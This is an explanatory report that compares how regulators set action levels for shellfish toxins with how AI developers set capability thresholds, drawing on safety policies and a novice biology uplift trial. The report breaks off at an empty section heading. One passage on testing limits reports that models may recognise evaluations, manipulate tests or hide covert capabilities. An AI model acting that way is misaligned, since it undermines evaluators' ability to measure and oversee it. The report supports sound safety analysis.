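# Setting Action Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities: What Shellfish Toxin Regulation Shows

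## How shellfish closures and AI capability thresholds work

Mussels, clams, oysters and scallops sometimes become poisonous to eat because of the microscopic algae they feed on. Food safety authorities test the flesh and close a harvest area when the toxin in a sample reaches a fixed limit, called the action level. They reopen the area once later samples meet set conditions. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies with a similar structure. A company names an ability that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then tests its new models for that ability and promises stronger safeguards if a test finds it.

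Shellfish authorities have been using action thresholds for much longer than AI developers have. They have had to decide where to set the limit, how far to trust the test, how often to take samples and what conditions must be met before they lift a restriction. AI developers now face versions of all these questions.

### Toxic algae and the animals that eat them

Bivalve molluscs, which have two hinged shells, feed by filtering microalgae out of seawater. They filter so much water that any toxins in the algae build up in their flesh. Only about 60 to 80 of the roughly 4,000 known species of phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae) can produce toxins, but when one of those multiplies into a bloom, the concentration in shellfish can become extreme. Investigators have found shellfish with 100 micrograms of paralytic toxin per gram of flesh. A lethal dose for a person is one to four milligrams,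 so 10 to 40 grams of such flesh could kill.

People who eat shellfish have almost no way to protect themselves from these toxins. *Marine Biotoxin Control for Molluscan Shellfish* (Wiggins and Anderson, 2022), an overview by two staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that neither cooking nor freezing destroys the toxins. The look of the water is also an unreliable guide, because some toxic blooms have no colour or grow well below the surface, while a dramatic red tide may be harmless. Even a microscope can fail, because the algae that cause amnesic shellfish poisoning include toxic and non-toxic species that look alike under ordinary magnification. Detecting the toxins therefore requires a chemical test or a test on animals.

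The United States regulates shellfish through the National Shellfish Sanitation Program, in which federal agencies, states and the industry take part. Its guide sets a closure level for each of five kinds of poisoning. Wiggins and Anderson list them as they stood in the 2019 edition:

- **Paralytic:** saxitoxins, mostly from *Alexandrium* algae, cause tingling, numbness and in bad cases respiratory paralysis; closure at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of flesh.
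- **Amnesic:** domoic acid, from *Pseudo-nitzschia*, causes vomiting, confusion and loss of short-term memory; closure at 2 milligrams per 100 grams.
- **Diarrhetic:** okadaic acid and related toxins, from *Dinophysis* and *Prorocentrum*, cause diarrhoea, vomiting and abdominal pain; closure at 0.16 milligrams per kilogram.
- **Neurotoxic:** brevetoxins, from *Karenia brevis*, cause numbness, dizziness and muscular aches; closure at 20 mouse units per 100 grams, a measure based on the toxin's effect on mice.
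- **Azaspiracid:** azaspiracids, from the very small *Azadinium*, cause nausea, vomiting, cramps and diarrhoea; closure at 0.16 milligrams per kilogram.

A mussel contaminated with paralytic toxins usually contains a mixture of related toxins of different strengths. To compare the mixture with the single paralytic limit, laboratories convert it into saxitoxin equivalents, the amount of pure saxitoxin that would be equally toxic. Some of the five syndromes also cause much more trouble than others. As of 2022, no US authority had ever needed to close an area for azaspiracids, and the only known American illnesses from them came from imported shellfish.

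### One harvest area, from sample to reopening

In this example, people gather mussels in a bay where toxic algae have appeared before. Because of that history, the state must keep a management plan for the bay, based on at least 36 samples taken over at least three years. A bay with no such history needs only a contingency plan. The state can count algae in the water and test shellfish when the count rises, or it can test the shellfish routinely, as it does here. The readings that follow are invented, but the limit is the real one for paralytic toxins.

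The first sample contains 30 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams and the next contains 55, so harvesting continues. The third contains 110, which is above the limit of 80, and the state must now place the bay in closed status, which prohibits harvesting. The plan must also provide for an embargo on contaminated shellfish, a recall of any that have reached the market, and notice to the public and to other agencies. Officials do not have to debate whether 110 is dangerous enough, because they settled that question when they adopted the limit.

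Sampling continues while the bay is closed. As the bloom fades, the mussels feed in cleaner water and gradually lose their toxin, and the readings fall to 70 and then 40. A single result under 80 does not automatically reopen the bay. The state must set reopening criteria in the plan, and it lifts the closure when the bay meets them.

The programme also accepts several quick screening tests as grounds for closing an area but not for reopening one. One of these is the Scotia Rapid Test, a strip that works rather like a pregnancy test. A state can use it to keep an open area open, to decide when to run the slower test on mice, or to make a precautionary closure, which means closing an area on an early sign, before an approved test has confirmed toxin above the limit. The difference makes sense because a mistaken reopening may poison someone, while a needless closure loses some days of harvest.

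Controlled access is a status between open and closed. Under it, a state allows harvest on extra conditions, such as requiring the harvester to hold every lot until a test shows it is safe. Wiggins and Anderson describe it as an option where routine monitoring is impractical.

FDA's *National Shellfish Sanitation Program (NSSP) Guide for the Control of Molluscan Shellfish* (2023), which replaced the 2019 edition, does not itself bind anyone under federal law. But the participating states have agreed to enforce its model rules as a minimum, so a mussel grower who thinks the limit is too strict cannot adopt a different one.

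### What a frontier AI safety policy contains

A frontier AI safety policy is a published document in which a developer sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one.

A company writing such a policy starts with a threat model, a plausible way an AI system could cause severe harm. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen safeguards or stop. It then runs evaluations to find out how close a model is to the threshold. When Anthropic assessed an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for biological risk, it measured how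 much the model helped novices and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

The safeguards are of two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies them has the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether the model can be released.

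The policies vary in how many of these elements they contain. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, so a quarter had no stated counterpart to a closure. Laws have begun to supplement the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, though developers still set those thresholds themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute, traces that law and parts of European regulation back to the voluntary policies.

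OpenAI offers the clearest recent example. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. At the High level the company must have safeguards in place before release, and at the Critical level it needs them during development too. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early tests of an upcoming model, Astra, it could not "rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity. It tightened security and monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. The August response resembles a precautionary shellfish closure, because OpenAI acted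 some weeks before it confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework when it confirmed this, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

Anthropic's policy is less clear-cut than the shellfish rules. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the ninth version since September 2023. One of its thresholds concerns automated research. It can be crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. The planned safeguards include logging all critical AI development work and searching the logs for security threats and misbehaviour. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final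 decisions about development and deployment.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filing with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the filing on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. But no test score on a single model settled whether the threshold had been met, and outsiders can interpret the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an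 early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April and currently in force, added a tier of "tracked" levels in some domains. The previous version, as METR quotes it, had a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by helping actors with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm, at severe scale, above what it would be without generative AI. The company checks for such levels throughout a model's life and prepares its mitigation plans in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safeguards before a model reaches a level.

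### Matching the parts

The parts of the two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Shellfish control | AI safety policy |
|---|---|
| Harvest area | Model |
| Toxin reading | Test score |
| Action level | Capability threshold |
| Closure | Withheld release |
| Controlled access | Release to vetted users only |
| Reopening | Lifted restriction |

The comparison is this report's own; neither shellfish regulators nor AI developers appear to have proposed it. Placing the two systems side by side in a table doesn't show that a rule from one will work in the other. Closures, for example, match only loosely. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed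 the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic imposed the pause itself and will decide when to end it, as if a shellfish grower had closed its own bay and could choose when to reopen it.

Three differences matter most for what can carry over. First, data on harm are scarce for AI. Shellfish regulators could work from the doses eaten by people who fell ill, whereas AI developers are mostly trying to prevent events that have not happened. OpenAI defines its Critical level by threats with "no ready precedent", which rules out a case record almost by definition.

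A model also may not show its full ability when tested. A laboratory may miss some of a mussel's toxin if the extraction is bad, but the mussel cannot hold any back. With a model, the result depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it and what tools they give it. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what the testers get from the model and what skilled users could achieve. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

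Finally, a model's capabilities do not decline over time the way toxin levels in shellfish do. A bay can reopen because the bloom ends, the shellfish clear the toxin, and a later sample can show that they have. A trained model left alone for six months can still do whatever it could do before, and people may have found better ways to use it. To lift a restriction, a developer needs a different reason, such as stronger safeguards or better evidence that the first evaluation overstated what the model could do.

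## How the shellfish action levels were chosen

Officials set the limit for paralytic toxins at 80 micrograms per 100 grams. That number fits the test they were using at least as well as it fits the poisonings they had on record. The Canadian account of the early controls suggests that they did not get it by dividing the smallest harmful dose by a safety factor. When European scientists worked from the harmful dose in 2009, they got a limit about a tenth as high.

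### From mouse units to micrograms

Nobody had yet purified the poison, so the first laboratories to measure it used its effect on mice. *Paralytic shellfish poisoning in eastern Canada* (Prakash, Medcof and Tennant, 1971) traces the method to Sommer and Meyer, who published it in 1937. Sommer and Meyer made an extract of the shellfish flesh, injected one millilitre into the abdomen of a 20-gram mouse and timed its death. They defined one mouse unit as the smallest amount that would kill the mouse in 15 minutes.

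A larger dose kills faster, so the time to death reveals the dose. For deaths between four and eight minutes after the injection, the relation is:

log₁₀(dose in mouse units) = 145 ÷ (time in seconds) − 0.2

A mouse that dies after eight minutes has received about 1.3 mouse units of poison, and one that dies after four minutes has received about 2.5. In the version of the test that Canada adopted, one millilitre of extract contains 1/200 of the poison in 100 grams of flesh, so the laboratory multiplies its reading by 200. The smallest reading, one mouse unit, therefore corresponds to 200 mouse units per 100 grams. Below that level, the mice survive and the laboratory treats the sample as free of poison.

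Today's limit very probably began as 400 mouse units per 100 grams, because laboratories could not report results by weight until chemists purified the poison in the 1950s. Japan, Argentina, Panama and several other countries still wrote their limits as 400 mouse units in the early 2000s, according to *Regulations and monitoring*, a survey of national rules by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

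The conversion from mouse units to micrograms depends on how sensitive the mice are. The Canadian government laboratory in Ottawa counted one mouse unit as 0.16 micrograms until May 1966, when it switched to a less sensitive strain and began using 0.22. By those factors, 400 mouse units is 64 or 88 micrograms. It is exactly 80 only if one mouse unit is 0.2 micrograms, so the 80-microgram limit appears to be a rounded conversion of the older 400-unit figure.

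Canada built up its controls in stages. After an outbreak in Digby County, Nova Scotia, in 1936, researchers surveyed the mussels of the Bay of Fundy, and the authorities agreed on standards for using toxic shellfish safely. In 1943 processors asked to can mussels for the wartime market. A wider survey found that the bay's soft-shell clams were sometimes toxic too, and the authorities banned mussel fishing there and put strict controls on clams. Few people thought these measures necessary until 1945, when shellfish poisoned people on both sides of the bay. In 1971 Prakash and colleagues reported that the control agencies "have agreed" that shellfish scoring under 80 are safe to sell. Their account of the control programme gives no calculation for the figure.

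Most other countries adopted the same limit. In the United States, FDA (2005) tied it explicitly to the test, advising staff that they could recommend legal action if one subsample from a lot reached 80 micrograms in the official mouse assay. FAO lists only a few exceptions, including 40 micrograms in the Philippines and 30 in Mexico. Mexico also used the mouse test, and the lowest amount that test could detect in Ottawa was 32 micrograms with one strain of mice and 44 with the other. A limit of 30 therefore rules out, in practice, any shellfish in which the test detects poison.

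### What the Canadian poisonings could support

From 1944 onwards, investigators in New Brunswick collected 131 records of people who had eaten toxic shellfish from areas where officials were monitoring the toxin. They knew roughly what each person had eaten and how toxic the local shellfish were at the time, and used this to estimate each dose. Of these people, 82 had no symptoms, 21 had mild poisoning (average dose about 1,000 micrograms), 20 had severe poisoning (about 1,900) and 8 had extreme poisoning (about 2,000).

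Prakash and colleagues gave little weight to those averages because people differed so much. A two-year-old girl collapsed after eating two steamed clams, which contained an estimated 96 micrograms of poison. A man of 65 ate two dozen raw clams, containing an estimated 8,300 micrograms, and suffered no more than she did. Shore residents also seemed to tolerate the poison better than visitors. Only one of 31 residents became ill, compared with 48 of 100 others. Prakash and colleagues wrote that the important figure for public health was the smallest dose that could cause illness. Among the adults poisoned in 1945, the smallest such dose was 160 micrograms, which gave a woman mild symptoms.

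Someone who eats 100 grams of shellfish at the limit takes in 80 micrograms of toxin, which is less than the child's dose. A 200-gram helping contains 160 micrograms, the same as the most sensitive adult's dose, and a 400-gram helping contains 320. The records therefore suggest that the limit is low enough for a small helping but too high for a large one.

The investigators assumed that cooking removes about 70% of the poison, and had already deducted this when estimating how much people swallowed. On the same assumption, a 400-gram helping that contained 320 micrograms when raw would deliver about 100 after cooking, provided that nobody drank the broth. That makes the limit of 80 micrograms per 100 grams look defensible, if not generous. But many of the records come from an outbreak in 1957, long after the controls began, so they could only have been used to check the limit, not to set it.

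Until 1969, every lot of canned clams had to test "poison-free", the strictest standard in the programme, and officials confiscated some lots that did not. "Poison-free" meant only that the extract did not kill the test mice. When the Ottawa laboratory switched to a different strain of mouse in 1966, the amount of toxin a lot could contain and still pass rose from 32 micrograms to 44, without any new evidence about human health. From 1969, a lot could be sold if it scored under 80 micrograms.

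### The European recalculation

*Marine biotoxins in shellfish* (2009), an opinion on saxitoxins from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), includes the calculation missing from the Canadian account. The European Commission had asked EFSA whether the EU's limits protected health, including the limit of 800 micrograms per kilogram for paralytic toxins (the same as 80 micrograms per 100 grams).

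EFSA's panel first looked for the lowest dose that had made people ill. It had reports on more than 500 people, of uneven quality. In one of the better documented incidents, in Norway in 1981, investigators tested leftover mussels and weighed the people who had eaten them. Eight out of ten had symptoms. The mildest cases started at 1.8 micrograms of toxin per kilogram of body weight, yet two people who had taken in about 3.6 felt nothing. A Canadian review of more than 90 people included only two illnesses at doses below 1.4. An Alaskan review put the lowest harmful dose at 0.2 but rated that figure very uncertain. The panel settled on about 1.5 micrograms per kilogram.

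The panel then divided by three to estimate a dose with no effect. It justified this small divisor by pointing out that many people had consumed much more than 1.5 micrograms per kilogram without symptoms, so 1.5 was probably already close to the threshold for the most sensitive people. It added no further factor for differences between people, because a group of 500 victims would include sensitive ones. The resulting acute reference dose, the amount a person can eat within a day without appreciable risk, is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 30 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult.

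To turn a dose into a limit, the panel needed a portion size. Data from five EU countries led it to 400 grams of shellfish meat, roughly what the heaviest 5% of eaters consume at a sitting. The rest is arithmetic:

implied limit = (0.5 µg/kg × 60 kg) ÷ 0.4 kg = 75 µg per kg of shellfish

At the legal limit of 800, the same portion contains 320 micrograms, or 5.3 per kilogram of body weight. That is over ten times the reference dose and three and a half times the lowest dose that the panel thought had made people ill. EFSA called this a concern for health.

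A critic could object to the large portion or to the divisor, so it is worth seeing how much depends on them. In 2004 an expert group convened by FAO, the World Health Organization and UNESCO's oceanographic commission had started from a slightly higher harmful dose, 2 micrograms per kilogram, and had also divided by three. It calculated limits for three portion sizes:

- 420 micrograms per kilogram of shellfish for a 100-gram portion
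- 170 for 250 grams
- 110 for 380 grams

Even the most lenient of these is about half the legal limit. EFSA's own figures give a limit near 800 only with a 100-gram portion and no safety factor, which yields 900. The 2004 group had rejected 100 grams as too small for judging acute risk, since it takes 250 grams to cover 97.5% of consumers in most of the countries with data.

The harmful dose is the weak point because in many reports nobody had tested the meal. Investigators analysed raw shellfish from the same beach or shop, sometimes collected on a different day, and guessed how much the victims had eaten. Most reports gave no body weights, so the panel assumed 60 kilograms. The true harmful dose was lower than 1.5 micrograms per kilogram if the victims were heavier than that, and higher if the investigators underestimated the toxin in the meal. The panel also compared its reference dose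 with the doses that kill laboratory animals by mouth, which are around 200 micrograms per kilogram, or 400 times higher. It took this gap as a sign that its figure, derived from human cases, was not over-cautious.

### A dose-response model from human cases

The panel had picked its harmful dose by inspecting the reports. Arnich and Thébault (2018), of the French food safety agency ANSES, tried to estimate it statistically in *Dose-Response Modelling of Paralytic Shellfish Poisoning (PSP) in Humans*. They found individual data on 329 people in 30 studies. Many records lacked essential information, such as the amount eaten, so the final model used data on 143 people from 13 studies, 113 with symptoms and 30 without.

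They sorted these people into five grades: no symptoms, mild, moderate, severe and dead. They fitted an ordinal model, which estimates how the chance of each grade changes with the logarithm of the dose. The estimated chance of some symptoms is 11% at 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight and 55% at 10 micrograms. The estimated chance of death is negligible at 1 microgram and about 7% at 100.

Arnich and Thébault's best estimate of the dose at which 10% of people would have symptoms is 0.88 micrograms per kilogram, with a confidence interval of 0.37 to 2.58. Their headline result is the lower end, 0.37, which they describe as the 10% dose itself. Risk assessors often use the lower end as a precaution, but Arnich and Thébault compare it directly with EFSA's 1.5 and call it four times lower, which makes the disagreement look bigger than it is.

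Under their fitted equation, an adult who eats 400 grams of shellfish at the legal limit of 800 micrograms per kilogram would have about a 40% chance of symptoms, and about a 14% chance of something worse than mild ones. EFSA's reference dose of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight is not quite free of effects on this model, since the chance of any symptoms is about 5%.

There are good reasons not to rely on these percentages. The doses have the same defects as EFSA's, because many come from the same outbreaks. The researchers graded 15 studies by how well each had established the dose. Only two rated high, meaning that investigators had analysed leftovers and asked people how much they had eaten, and two were too few to fit a model. With all 15, dose explained less than 1% of the variation in severity. When the researchers removed the two studies furthest from the rest, the figure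 rose to about 30%. This may have removed bad data, but it also discarded evidence against a clear relationship between dose and severity.

People who eat toxic shellfish and feel fine seldom appear in the medical literature, so Arnich and Thébault accept that their model may overstate the risk. The model supports the claim that some people react at doses the legal limit allows, but it is much weaker evidence of how many do.

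### Why the limit stayed where it was

In its 2009 summary of all the regulated toxins, also titled *Marine biotoxins in shellfish*, EFSA repeated that the limit for paralytic toxins was not protective enough for people who eat large portions. The EU did not lower it. *Marine biotoxins*, a guidance page from Seafish, the body that supports the British seafood industry, gives the same limit of 800 micrograms per kilogram for the United Kingdom. Four main arguments support keeping the limit, and they differ in strength.

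The most practical objection to the limit of 75 micrograms per kilogram implied by EFSA's calculation was that the official mouse assay could not measure anything below about 370. An inspector using it to enforce 75 would have passed shellfish at 300. The approved chemical method was more sensitive, but EFSA noted that laboratories would have to modify and revalidate it before using it for a much stricter limit. This was a good reason not to adopt 75 in 2009, but it does not justify 800, because inspectors could have used the mouse assay to enforce a limit of 500.

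Another argument is based on experience. EFSA knew of no recent reports of paralytic poisoning from shellfish eaten in European countries. According to FAO, some mussels on Italy's Adriatic coast exceeded the limit in May 1994, but no health problems were reported. Prakash and colleagues wrote in 1971 that, in eastern Canada, commercially processed shellfish had caused only about 1% of known illnesses and no recorded case for 12 years.

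This record is good evidence that the controls as a whole prevent serious poisoning. It is weaker evidence about the limit of 800 itself, since few people ever eat 400 grams of shellfish right at that level, and someone whose lips tingle for an evening may not see a doctor. EFSA similarly pointed out that without a formal system for reporting such illness, nobody can assume it does not occur.

Cooking offers some protection too, as the Canadian figures showed, but much of the lost poison ends up in the liquid, which people drink as soup or chowder. European rules take account of heating in one case. Since 1996 they have let producers harvest Mediterranean cockles containing up to 300 micrograms of poison per 100 grams, provided the producers heat them and tests show the finished product is under 80.

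Finally, a stricter limit would take a lot of food off the market. EFSA calculated that 25% of samples within the legal limit for saxitoxins exceeded the level implied by its reference dose. That estimate was low because EFSA counted unmeasurably small amounts of toxin as zero.

The mouse test best explains why the limit was set at 80 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams of shellfish, or about 400 mouse units, though the evidence is circumstantial. The test is most accurate when mice die in four to eight minutes. An undiluted extract kills them in that time only if the flesh contains roughly 260 to 500 mouse units per 100 grams, a range that includes 400. The limit is also twice the smallest amount the test can detect. The poisonings showed that a limit somewhere in this region would prevent severe illness, and decades with few commercial cases then gave regulators little reason to reconsider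 it. However, the health evidence does not single out 80 micrograms or provide the margin of safety that people usually expect from a food limit.

### Domoic acid

The limit for domoic acid is more clearly connected to harm. In late 1987 mussels from Prince Edward Island made more than 100 people in Canada ill and killed at least three. Some survivors lost the ability to form new memories. Investigators traced the illness to domoic acid, which nobody had recognised as a shellfish poison. Canada set a guideline of 20 milligrams per kilogram of mussel flesh. According to FAO, most other countries with a limit for the toxin adopted the same figure.

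The 2004 expert group's figures show how much protection the legal limit of 20 milligrams of domoic acid per kilogram of shellfish gives. From human cases, the group took 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight as the lowest harmful dose, then divided it by ten. That leaves 6 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult, which implies a limit of 24 milligrams per kilogram of shellfish for a 250-gram portion and 16 for a 380-gram one, with the legal limit between the two. For saxitoxins the group had divided by only three because, according to Arnich and Thébault, the recorded victims covered a wide range of people and mild paralytic illness soon passes.

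A 60-kilogram adult would need to eat about three kilograms of mussels at the domoic acid limit to reach the lowest harmful dose. At the saxitoxin limit, about 110 grams would be enough, using EFSA's estimate of the harmful dose.

EFSA nevertheless judged the domoic acid limit insufficient too. Its reference dose was 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, less than a third of the 2004 group's, which implied a limit of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram of shellfish. Two of the arguments for leaving the saxitoxin limit alone do not apply here, because the standard chemical tests could already measure domoic acid at 4.5 milligrams and only 3.5% of legal samples exceeded that level. Regulators still kept the limit at 20 milligrams, perhaps because they thought the existing margin was sufficient or were reluctant to depart from a number their trading partners also used. An inadequate test therefore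 can't fully explain why these limits so rarely change.

### The other toxins, and the limits that changed

EFSA made the same calculation for each toxin group the EU regulated. The table gives the results as of 2009, in micrograms.

| Toxin group | EU limit, per kg of shellfish | Reference dose, per kg of body weight | Implied limit for a 400 g portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxitoxins | 800 | 0.5 | 75 |
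| Domoic acid | 20,000 | 30 | 4,500 |
| Okadaic acid | 160 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Azaspiracids | 160 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Pectenotoxins | 160 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Yessotoxins | 1,000 | 25 | 3,750 |

For okadaic acid and azaspiracids, a large portion of shellfish at the limit gives a dose of about 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. That is the lowest harmful dose the 2004 group found for okadaic acid and two and a half times the lowest it found for azaspiracids. The azaspiracid limit is also about the lowest level the mouse test could reliably detect. EFSA cites a study in which the test detected these toxins 95% of the time at 160 micrograms and only about 5% of the time at 80. The US has a limit for brevetoxins in mouse units, but the EU did not regulate them, and the 2004 group thought the data too poor to set a reference dose.

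The EU did change its limits for pectenotoxins and yessotoxins. Both had been regulated largely because extracts containing them killed mice when injected. *Risk Assessment of Shellfish Toxins* (Munday and Reeve, 2013) points out that there is no evidence that either has ever made a person ill. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had recommended that countries stop regulating them. In 2013 the EU raised its yessotoxin limit to 3.75 milligrams per kilogram, the figure that EFSA's calculation implied. In 2021 it removed pectenotoxins from its list of regulated toxins.

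Munday and Reeve argue that even EFSA's reference doses for pectenotoxins and yessotoxins were probably too strict. The one for pectenotoxins was based on intestinal damage in a single mouse, which had received a sample of unknown purity. Okadaic acid appeared to have caused the damage. The same algae produce it, and it is hard to separate from pectenotoxins. A well-characterised sample had no effect on mice at 20 times the dose. For yessotoxins, the evidence was slight swelling in the heart tissue of dosed mice, but one of the undosed mice had similar changes.

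The EU thus loosened a limit where the new science allowed it, but left in place the four limits that EFSA had called insufficiently protective. Commercial interests may partly explain this, given the cost of a stricter saxitoxin limit, but the evidence also differed. The yessotoxin limit of 1 milligram kept shellfish off the market to prevent an illness that nobody had ever observed, whereas tightening the other limits meant relying on doses that investigators had estimated after the shellfish had been eaten.

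## Choosing a capability threshold for an AI model

A shellfish inspector compares a toxin reading with a limit of 80 micrograms, but AI developers have no such figure. They describe in words what a dangerous model would let someone do, and later have to decide which test results would show that a model fits the description.

### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A model crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some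 recent PhDs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in more general terms. In announcing its 2025 framework, it defined High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on expected harm. In the version of its framework that METR compared with other companies' policies, a model reaches the threshold if its help with major attacks adds to expected harm at a severe scale. Anthropic's cyber tiers are in a compliance framework that it published to meet California's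 law, and its main policy has no cyber threshold.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold can be crossed in two ways. One is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is the doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of its models grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

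9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year

That standard is demanding, and it differs from doubling each researcher's output because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. OpenAI's High threshold is closer to a measure of the effect on individual researchers. A model reaches it, roughly, when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable engineering assistant would.

### Risk, capability or computing power

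Most of these are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A threshold can also apply to risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

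People ultimately care about risk, and a risk threshold takes a developer's safeguards into account. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is less dangerous behind a good filter than as a free download. A government could also compare the risk figure with the risks it tolerates from dams or aircraft. But nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed, so a developer that wanted to release a model could choose optimistic values for both.

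A threshold on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations unless its developer shows otherwise. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Developers know the figure before they start training, so a regulator can tell them early that the rules will apply. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce more ability from the same number of operations. Similarly, a high count of algae in a bay is a good reason to test the mussels, but it doesn't show how much toxin is in them.

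Capability thresholds fall between the two. A developer can test for a capability without guessing how many terrorists there are, but somebody still has to explain why that level of capability is dangerous. EFSA's calculation turned a safe dose into a concentration that inspectors could measure. A developer could similarly use a risk estimate to choose a capability threshold, publish the reasoning, and then judge each model by its capability.

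### A laboratory trial in place of poisoning records

To choose a threshold, the developer needs to know how much a given capability raises the chance of harm. The closest equivalent to the shellfish poisoning records is an uplift trial, in which researchers give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare what the groups achieve.

Companies had published few human uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. Anthropic's participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without its model Claude. Such a trial tests whether a model improves a written plan, but not whether it helps someone carry the plan out.

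In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

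The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The graders did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

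The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial showed some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

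The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent at this work within eight weeks. It also makes a benefit above about two and a half times unlikely for people like these. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, and it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A more skilled group might have got more help. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which real attackers would have to find for themselves.

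The trial also does not provide dose-response data. EFSA had reports on more than 500 people, whereas only nine people in this trial completed the central tasks. The closest measure to a dose was how heavily each person used the models, which did not clearly predict success at growing cells. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with models of different strengths to draw a dose-response curve.

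### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

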